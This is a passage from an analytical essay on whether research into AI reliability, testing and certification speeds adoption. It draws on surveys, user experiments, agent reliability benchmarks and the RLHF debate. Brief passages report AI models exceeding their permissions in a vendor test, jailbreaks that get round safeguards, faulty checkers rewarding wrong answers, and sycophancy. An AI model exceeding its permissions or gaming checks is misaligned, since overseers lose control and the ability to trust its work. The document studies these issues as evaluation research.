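Software development is also a major use of AI, so programmers are adopters as well as producers. In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work, although 30% had little or no trust in the quality of its output. In interviews, developers compared AI to online forums, whose answers they use but do not automatically believe. Developers can usually run code before relying on it, so a lack of trust need not stop them from trying AI. Existing tests may provide much of the assurance this use requires.

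DORA's survey cannot show whether greater trust would lead to more use. It measured AI adoption by combining how often people turned to AI, how much they relied on it and how much they trusted it. Since trust is part of the measure, a link between trust and adoption would be partly true by definition.

DORA's measures of delivery are more informative. Throughput covers how often a team releases changes, how long each change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. Instability covers the share of releases that need urgent repair and the share made only to fix earlier problems. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. By 2025, greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Of the ten outcomes DORA studied, only individuals'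 sense of their own effectiveness was more strongly associated with AI adoption than instability was.

Teams that used more AI were therefore faster but not more careful. DORA considered whether speed might make up for the instability, for instance by letting teams repair faults sooner. It found no evidence that AI reduced the harm from unstable delivery, which was still associated with worse products and more burnout. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

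Testing is a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, write that a larger volume of changes leads to instability when teams lack controls such as strong automated testing. They give no estimate of how much testing helps. DORA also identified seven practices that went with greater benefits from AI, and automated testing is not on the list. Three related practices are:

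- **Frequent commits.** Developers often save their changes to a version control system, which keeps a history of the program. Where they did so more often, AI went with a larger gain in individual effectiveness.
- **Rollback.** Developers return to an earlier version when a change goes wrong. Where they did this more often, AI went with a larger gain in team performance.
- **Small batches.** Developers release a little code at a time, which makes each change easier to check. AI then went with better products and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in individual effectiveness.

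Rollback can make a fault much less damaging, though it does not prevent it. If rollback reduced the cost of an uncaught failure in the earlier checking example from 200 to 20, AI would be worth using without a check at a success rate of 67% rather than 95%. Research that makes failures easier to reverse could therefore speed adoption even if AI systems became no more reliable. It would not help with failures that nobody can undo, such as the release of private data.

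In the report's foreword, the software researcher Gene Kim describes a trial of generative AI at Adidas that also suggests quick feedback matters. Productivity rose by 20% to 30% in teams that received quick feedback on their changes and could work independently of other systems. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central planning software received feedback more slowly and gained little or nothing. The teams that gained had both independence and quick feedback, so the trial does not show how much the feedback contributed by itself.

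DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) expects productivity to dip when an organisation first adopts AI, as in the J-curve of the economic models. One cause is the "verification tax", the time developers spend reviewing AI-generated code. The report calls automated testing and continuous integration keys to recovering from the dip.

DORA's example of a company with 500 technical staff shows how much money might be at stake. It assumes that productivity falls by 15% for three months, at a cost of $3.3 million. It also assumes that AI raises the number of releases from 50 to 56 a year and the share that fail from 5% to 6%. Each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, so the additional failures cost $344,000 a year. Better testing would save $224,000 of that if it kept the failure rate at 5%. It would save another $1.1 million if it shortened the fall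 in productivity by one month.

On these figures, testing would be worth more for restoring speed than for preventing failures. But the figures are assumptions for a planning calculator, and testing could remove only part of the dip because staff also need time to learn the new tools. DORA wrote the report with a consulting team at Google Cloud, which has a commercial interest in persuading companies that an early loss from AI will turn into a profit.

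The survey has other limits. DORA describes its 2025 results as comparisons between people and does not claim that they show cause and effect. Respondents also reported their own performance, which people can misjudge, as a trial of AI tools with experienced developers has shown. And 61% had never used AI agents that make changes without direct oversight. Agents can produce far more code for people to check, so the results may understate how much testing matters now.

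### Producers and customers

Most of these findings concern how fast producers work. The GitHub studies count changes to software, and the Microsoft and IBM study measures defects and development time. None measures how many customers adopted the software. Faster production could still speed diffusion, because firms write much of the software they need to put a new technology to use. Better testing tools could make that work cheaper, although Bresnahan's estimates suggest that the work is a small part of the total cost of co-invention.

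Google's choice of reliability targets offers some evidence about customers. It might promise businesses that a service such as Gmail will be available 99.9% of the time each quarter, agree to pay penalties if it breaks the promise, and set a stricter internal target. A business can then rely on the service without inspecting Google's systems, much as a factory owner could rely on approved electrical fittings. The penalty also makes Google bear some of the loss from a failure, which gives it a reason to invest in assurance.

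After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower reliability target than its business products because it considered adding features quickly more important. It evidently judged that more features would increase unpaid consumer use faster than fewer interruptions would. These decisions fit the economic models, but they reflect only what a supplier believed its customers wanted. Google does not report how many businesses signed up because of a guarantee, or how many viewers YouTube would have lost by being less reliable.

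Customers also cannot respond to improvements they do not notice. Google found that users' internet providers typically cause between 0.01% and 1% of requests to fail. Once a service fails less often than that, its remaining errors are hard to distinguish from a bad connection. Better testing is then more likely to bring ordinary users new features than to make them trust the service more.

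## Experiments on how people use unreliable AI

Experiments can show whether trusting AI leads people to use it, unlike surveys such as DORA's, because researchers choose at random who sees a more reliable system or learns more about its quality. Use can rise when researchers make a system fail less often, help people see how reliable it is, or merely make it look reliable. But merely making it look reliable cannot help people make better decisions, and it may lead them to accept answers they should have rejected.

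### How strongly people react to errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied how often an AI tool failed. They showed 577 US adults the tool attempting ten diagrams, which had three to seven boxes and sometimes a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. If their bid was at least as high as a random price, they paid that price and used the tool, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

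The average bid for the tool was $0.27 after participants saw one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Seeing more errors reduced use, but only modestly. With a $0.50 prize, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth $0.45 and one that works half the time is worth $0.25, so the tool's value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had some reason to expect it to work less often for them than it had in the examples they saw. Even so, if people generally respond this weakly, research that makes AI fail less often will raise its value by more than it raises its use.

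Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are surprising and make a tool seem unpredictable. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that people tolerate errors a human would not make. But the experiment does not test whether people would pay for a system whose failures they can predict, because both patterns were about equally easy to spot and no group saw failures scattered at random.

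### Information about quality

People often have to choose between AI systems they have never tried. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) recreated this choice in an experiment with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, based on earlier studies.

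Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score. Every good system scored highly, but so did a third of the bad ones. The table shows what participants did and the chance, calculated from the experiment's design, that an AI system would be right. The delegation figures combine both groups.

| Bad systems in every ten | AI right if chosen at random | AI right if chosen by score | Decisions delegated | Extra right decisions in ten with scores |
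|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The scores had no significant effect on the amount of delegation in any row. They should have had one when six in ten systems were bad, because they then turned delegating from a worse choice than deciding alone into a better one. The scores did change which systems people chose, so people made better decisions with about the same amount of AI use.

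For another 30 people, nine in ten of the systems were bad, but they received enough information to identify the good one with certainty. Full information raised delegation to 57.7% of decisions, from about a third among people with less information, and participants got three more decisions right in every ten than people who saw only names. They still made the remaining decisions themselves, which cost them nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

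Delegation also declined gradually as bad systems became more common, whereas the blind user in Gans's model delegates everything above a certain reliability and nothing below it. People delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. Adoption may therefore respond less sharply to better information than the economic models predict. However, the experiment's bad systems were exaggerated, since they were right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which is much worse than tossing a coin.

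### Labels and approval

A certification label is simpler than an accuracy score, but people have to trust whoever awarded it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a "trustworthy AI" label in three experiments. Participants read about a fictional system, such as one that screens job applications, and rated their intention to use it on a seven-point scale.

In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised intention by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points and a label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. The researchers recruited most of these participants through social media and personal messages, and many were students. The third experiment used 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population, and the effect was smaller. Intention averaged 4.04 with the detailed label and 3.40 without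 it. The label worked about equally well for high-stakes uses, such as job applications, and low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. In a survey of 302 people, Scharowski et al. (2023), *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, had also found that labels raised willingness to use AI for both.

In the third experiment, labelling one system also lowered ratings of the unlabelled one. People who rated one labelled and one unlabelled system gave the unlabelled one 3.03 for intention, while people who saw no labels gave the same system 3.32. Some of the demand for certified AI may therefore come from people who would otherwise have used uncertified AI. Taken at face value, these figures imply that labels would raise average intention only if about a third or more of systems had one. However, the researchers explicitly told participants that the unlabelled system had no certificate, and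 few companies would advertise that.

Because the systems were fictional, the label could not lead anyone to a better decision, and participants could not tell whether it was deserved. Underwriters Laboratories' label was informative because about half of the products it tested failed. In these experiments, a label given to every applicant might have raised people's intention to use the systems just as much. The experiments are good evidence that looking reliable makes people more willing to use AI, but they cannot show that certification helps people choose good systems.

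Patients also respond more to some kinds of assurance than to others. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 US adults to imagine that a doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each person compared 16 pairs of labels and chose the device they would be more likely to use. The following information raised the chance that they would choose a device:

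| Information on the label | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A health care provider checks the results | 17.9 |
| The device improves on usual care | 15.6 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 14.9 |
| Regulatory approval | 13.3 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | 9.0 |
| External validation instead of internal | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | 0.7 (could be chance) |

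External validation, which tests a tool on patients other than those its developers used, had little effect. Such testing might have exposed the faults of Epic's sepsis tool before hospitals relied on it, but the patients may have assumed that a device their doctor recommended had already passed it. If so, research on validation and auditing would affect patients mainly through regulators and doctors, who can use the results to decide what to approve or recommend.

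These percentages do not measure how many more patients would adopt the device, because participants had to choose one of the two. In a second experiment, participants rated labels one at a time. Approval, high accuracy and checking by a provider again raised their stated intention to use the device, while external validation and proactive audits had no clear effect. But in 72% of all ratings, participants said they were somewhat or very likely to use it, so most were already willing in principle.

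### Aids for checking answers

Tools that help people check an AI system's answers can make people more likely to accept those answers, for good or bad reasons. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals and asked them to identify the wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the total. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages a search program ranked most relevant, and the third read an explanation written by an AI model.

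The last two columns of the table follow from the average acceptance and accuracy in each group:

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 72% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 65% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 87% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy was 81% to 86%, with no significant difference between the groups. This average hid the problem with the explanations, because most of the AI's answers were right and someone who accepted nearly all of them would still score well. People who read explanations also trusted the AI more, although all three groups were judging the same AI.

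Suppose, as in the checking example from the economic models, that the AI is right nine times in ten, a success is worth 10, an uncaught failure costs 200 and each check costs 2. People who accepted and rejected answers at the rates in the table would gain about 1.7 per task with passages and 0.9 with the full article. With explanations, which a firm would choose if it measured only speed and acceptance, they would lose about 5.1 per task.

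This was a severe test of explanations, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, while participants believed they were reading an independent check. The model sometimes produced reasons against a wrong answer anyway. Explanations that gave reasons for and against each answer might mislead people less. People who saw passages rejected more right answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, people were most accurate with the full article, although its advantage over passages could have been due to chance.

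*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews similar experiments and reports much the same pattern. Links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings have little effect. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. But telling people where a system tends to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. Testing research can supply this information, so it may improve decisions even when it does not make the system more accurate.

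### Experienced programmers

The best-known trial of AI at work measured how long tasks took and did not vary the AI's reliability. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

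Unreliable output probably caused part of the 19% slowdown. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of this work, so eliminating this work would have removed more than half of the slowdown. Programmers also spent time writing instructions, waiting, and trying suggestions that they later threw away. They could have avoided some of this if they had known in advance which tasks the AI would do badly.

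When METR allowed the programmers to use AI on a task, they could still choose not to, but they used it on about 84% of such tasks with usable recordings. They used a tool that slowed them down because they thought it made them faster. Accurate information about its effects would probably have led them to use it less, as the economic models predict for people who begin with too much trust.

These results are for the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates are consistent with no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected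 AI to shorten substantially.

The true savings were probably larger. METR reports that more programmers now refused to do half their work without AI, and that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. More recently, the research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to a public OpenAI software project. On 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they completed work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. AI models estimated how long the work would have taken, and Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. None of these figures separates gains in reliability from gains in capability.

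### From short experiments to firms

Apart from METR's trials, most of these experiments used brief tasks with little at stake. The experiment by Irons and colleagues took 17 minutes on average, and participants lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer. The delegation experiment took about 25 minutes, and a wrong decision meant losing about ten cents. It also replaced the ten AI systems after every decision, so participants couldn't learn one system's strengths and weaknesses the way people do at work. More experience might make people better at deciding when to use AI, or less careful about checking it.

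Experiments that require people to judge every answer also cannot show how often people would check unprompted. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a US survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. But even people who check may miss most errors, as those who read model-written explanations did.

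None of these experiments measured real purchases. In the studies of labels and patients, participants stated intentions or made hypothetical choices. Participants bid real money for the diagram tool, but the researchers had given it to them as an allowance.

The experiments also studied individuals, whereas firms make many of the decisions that determine how far AI spreads. A firm can test a system on its own records, negotiate penalties for failure and pay specialists to read an audit. Firms may therefore respond more to evidence of reliability and less to labels than the people in these experiments did. But the managers who buy a system often don't use it themselves. A hospital might test a diagnostic tool carefully before choosing it, and its staff might still accept wrong answers because the explanations sound convincing.

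## Measurements of AI models: is assurance separate from capability?

The people in these experiments could not change an AI system's reliability, but developers can. If each more capable model is also more reliable, assurance research does little to speed adoption, because the reliability would have come anyway. If reliability lags behind capability, a shortage of assurance research may be what holds adoption back. Researchers have measured how closely reliability tracks capability, and the results depend on the kind of reliability.

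### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The team, which includes Narayanan, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

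| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether success survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures) and the Brier score, which combines the two |
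| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful its violations are |

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

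Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail at random in 20% of calls. After an agent finished a task, the team asked it how confident it was. Another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall consistency is the average across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs on five tasks. One always completes three of the tasks and never completes the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other completes every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. A firm could give the first agent the three tasks it always completes, but it could not safely give the second agent any of the five.

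Discrimination measures how often an agent is more confident on a task it completed than on a task it failed. Suppose an agent completes two tasks, with confidence of 80% and 60%, and fails two others, with confidence of 70% and 50%. The completed task has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a completed and a failed task, so discrimination is 0.75. If the confidence scores were random, discrimination would average 0.5.

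An agent can be well calibrated and still be bad at discriminating between its correct and incorrect results. If it succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which results to check. The clerk in the earlier insurance example saved time only because she could use the confidence score to pick out the doubtful claims, and the "calibrated" user in Gans's model benefits for the same reason. Much of the value that economists attribute to calibration therefore depends on discrimination.

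### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Models from all three companies had similar scores, so the problem seems to affect the whole industry.

Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, although most agents remained severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that most models' confidence still gave almost no indication of which tasks they had failed. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Users therefore learned more about how often an agent would fail, but little more about which tasks it would fail.

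Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The resources they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

Some assurance problems were much closer to a solution. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats, though rewording the instructions still made several models perform worse on GAIA. The newest models also broke fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations did little harm. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The need for more assurance research therefore probably varies by problem. Better recovery from failed web requests would probably add little, but agents that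 warn users more reliably when an answer is wrong could be much more useful.

The overall reliability score is harder to interpret. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Safety improved, so including it would have made progress look faster. But the overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even when confidence becomes no more informative. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds nine times in ten and always reports 90% scores 0.91. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. The predictability part of the score should therefore have risen along with accuracy, which makes the small overall gain more striking.

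The consistency measure also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, as is one that nearly always succeeds. Under their formula, an agent with 10% accuracy must score at least 0.64 for outcome consistency, and one with 95% accuracy at least 0.81, but one with 50% accuracy can score zero. A model's consistency score may therefore fall simply because its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, and it would recover if accuracy then reached 95%. This may partly explain why small models scored well, and part of the lag may disappear as models become more accurate.

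Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder ones. This is a good reason to expect a gap between accuracy and reliability on the newest and most difficult uses of AI. It is less convincing for a firm that only wants AI to read its invoices, since accuracy on that one task could become high enough to make separate assurance unnecessary.

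How accurate an agent must be is a matter of judgement. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that language model agents are on track to reach it. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising at a constant rate. But they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, in which case progress would slow well before then.

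The study is also limited because it used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and relied on agents to rate their own confidence, although another method might predict failures better. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, wrote that some of the twelve metrics may overlap, so the total could count the same property twice. Faulty tests can make an agent look unreliable. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the flawed τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every model, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

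In another set of measurements, reliability rose with capability, but less than in proportion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model should complete half the time. The 80% horizon requires success four times in five. According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for its predecessor o3, an increase of 49%. The 80% horizon rose by only 25%, from 20 to 25 minutes. The comparison covers only two models from 2025, and an 80% success rate is an average, so it does not show whether the failures are predictable.

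Errors may also change in kind as models grow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer, from variance, the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. In a synthetic test described in the paper, variance came to dominate the error as models became larger. This can happen even if larger models make fewer inconsistent errors. If a small model makes 20 errors of each kind and a large one makes 2 biased and 8 inconsistent errors, the inconsistent share rises from 50% to 80% while their number falls from 20 to 8. Inconsistent errors are harder to plan around, but a firm can catch many of them by running a task several times and comparing the results, which does not work when the model makes the same mistake every time.

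Models newer than those in the reliability study have continued to improve at following rules. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, OpenAI reports testing whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI tells customers that they can therefore delegate work with more confidence. This is a single test by the seller, and it cannot show whether greater capability or better alignment produced the result, because the new model had both. Such comparisons may become harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

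### Safety benchmarks that track capability

An earlier study asked the same question about benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that some safety scores rose simply because models became more capable. They compared models that are now obsolete, but the method is still useful:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
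2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination became the capability score. Among 26 chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

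The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from one more capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

| Benchmark or measure | What a good score requires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
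| ANLI | Understanding text chosen to fool older models | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Brier score | Accurate and well-calibrated confidence | 96% (with accuracy) |
| Calibration error | Well-calibrated confidence | 20% (with accuracy) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
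| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined tracked general capability closely. The title refers to presenting general progress as progress on safety. The paper advises safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models become more capable, because other problems will probably shrink without special effort.

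Ren and colleagues distrust several intuitive arguments, including one very close to the claim that assurance speeds diffusion. It holds that self-driving cars are not widespread because they are not robust enough, so research on robustness is research on capability. Their measurements support this for some kinds of robustness but not others. More capable models coped better with misleading or altered text, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A developer who waits for better models might therefore gain robustness to misleading or altered text without working on it, but would still have to work on resistance to jailbreaks.

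Capability and safety could be highly correlated without either causing the other, because the companies that can afford the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. The method also compares models only with one another, so a safety benchmark could correlate perfectly with capability even if every model were too unsafe to use.

Later results suggest that targeted work can improve calibration. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that more accurate models were barely better calibrated, and that chat models had 11.5% more calibration error on average than base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Rabanser and colleagues later found better calibration in newer models. They suspect that developers trained for it deliberately, but cannot confirm this because of the companies' secrecy. The two studies measured confidence differently, so their figures are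 not directly comparable. If Rabanser and colleagues are right, this form of assurance came from targeted research rather than from greater capability.

### Training on human feedback

The best-known research to improve both safety and usefulness is on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Before this training, a language model mainly continues text plausibly, so it may respond to a question with more questions; afterwards, it usually tries to answer.

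Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, regarded it as a basic step in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defends that work against the charge that it sped up dangerous progress. He argues that researchers could hardly study harder problems, such as models that learn to mislead the people judging them, without first building the simple version. He accepts that RLHF made AI more useful but says the commercial effect was small at the time, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF soon anyway.

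A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released more than two years before ChatGPT. In the critic's view, RLHF had removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots, and ChatGPT's success had added about $10 billion to investment in AI.

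Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than GPT-3, was easy to use, and was built for conversation. He said people had not noticed how much language models had improved, and that some product would soon have shown them. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size, and estimated that very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. The critic thought the effect was larger, because more of the new money would go directly towards very advanced AI.

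Two comparisons offer only weak evidence of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI had trained one version of its model on the answers that reviewers rated highest and the next version with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at dialogue. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data. For the second comparison, the critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which argued with users and invented facts. The critic believed that Sydney was commercially unviable and that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, so unreliability did restrict what people could do with the product.

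The dispute is mostly about how soon advanced AI will arrive. The case for a large effect is stronger for the spread of AI that already existed, because training turned a text predictor into an assistant that people could use even if they could not have used the earlier version. However, RLHF research sped up adoption only to the extent that RLHF worked better than the next best method would have. If that method was nearly as good, as Christiano believed, the research brought adoption forward only slightly.

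RLHF also shows that one piece of research can improve some kinds of reliability and harm others. Training for chat made models better at following instructions, but they were worse calibrated in the 2024 comparison. People who judge answers may prefer a confident one to a cautious one, and a model trained on their choices would learn to sound confident. That could increase use, as convincing explanations did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

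### Training on automatic checks

When a program can check an answer, developers do not need people to judge it. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses the checker itself as the source of feedback:

1. Developers collect tasks with results that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with automated tests.
2. The model attempts each task many times.
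3. The checker passes or fails each attempt.
4. The training program adjusts the model to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
5. Developers repeat the process, adding harder tasks as the model improves.

Suppose a model attempts a task 16 times and passes four times, for an average score of 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus that average. The four successes get a weight of +0.75 each and the 12 failures get −0.25 each, so training pushes the model towards what it did in the successes. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works on tasks the model can already do sometimes.

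The loop improves capability and reliability together. If training raises the model's accuracy on this task from 25% to 100%, its outcome consistency also rises, from 0.25 to 1. This is a gain in capability on a benchmark that measures average success, and it is also a gain in reliability for a firm that could not rely on a model that worked one time in four.

The quality of the checker limits the result of training. If two of the 12 wrong attempts contain a fault that the tests miss, they pass too, and training reinforces them as strongly as the correct ones. Better tests would prevent this and also help a customer decide whether to accept the finished program. Research on automatic checking therefore helps both to train models and to establish trust in their work. Programs that check mathematical proofs can serve both purposes too.

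Evidence of the loop's effect on progress is suggestive. In August 2025, after developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon on METR's software tasks was doubling every 135 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Progress was faster, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible on easily checked programming tasks. Developers were also training much larger models, so the estimate does not show how much of the speedup came from verifiable rewards.

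By 2026, models had nearly perfect scores on some tests whose answers a program can check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and credits the model to combined advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Models have done less well on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model can miss that standard because it lacks an ability or because it is unreliable, but the gap between the test scores and the work results is what one would expect if training had advanced fastest where answers are easy to check.

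Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest that training on verifiable rewards may make models more uneven across tasks, because it pushes them towards specific goals. They have not tested this, and their one worked example shows the opposite. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above, so the gap shrank from about 3.0 standard deviations to 1.8. Two tests are too few to establish a trend. If training does favour checkable tasks, the more valuable kind of assurance research would become finding ways to check other tasks, such as legal advice or management decisions.

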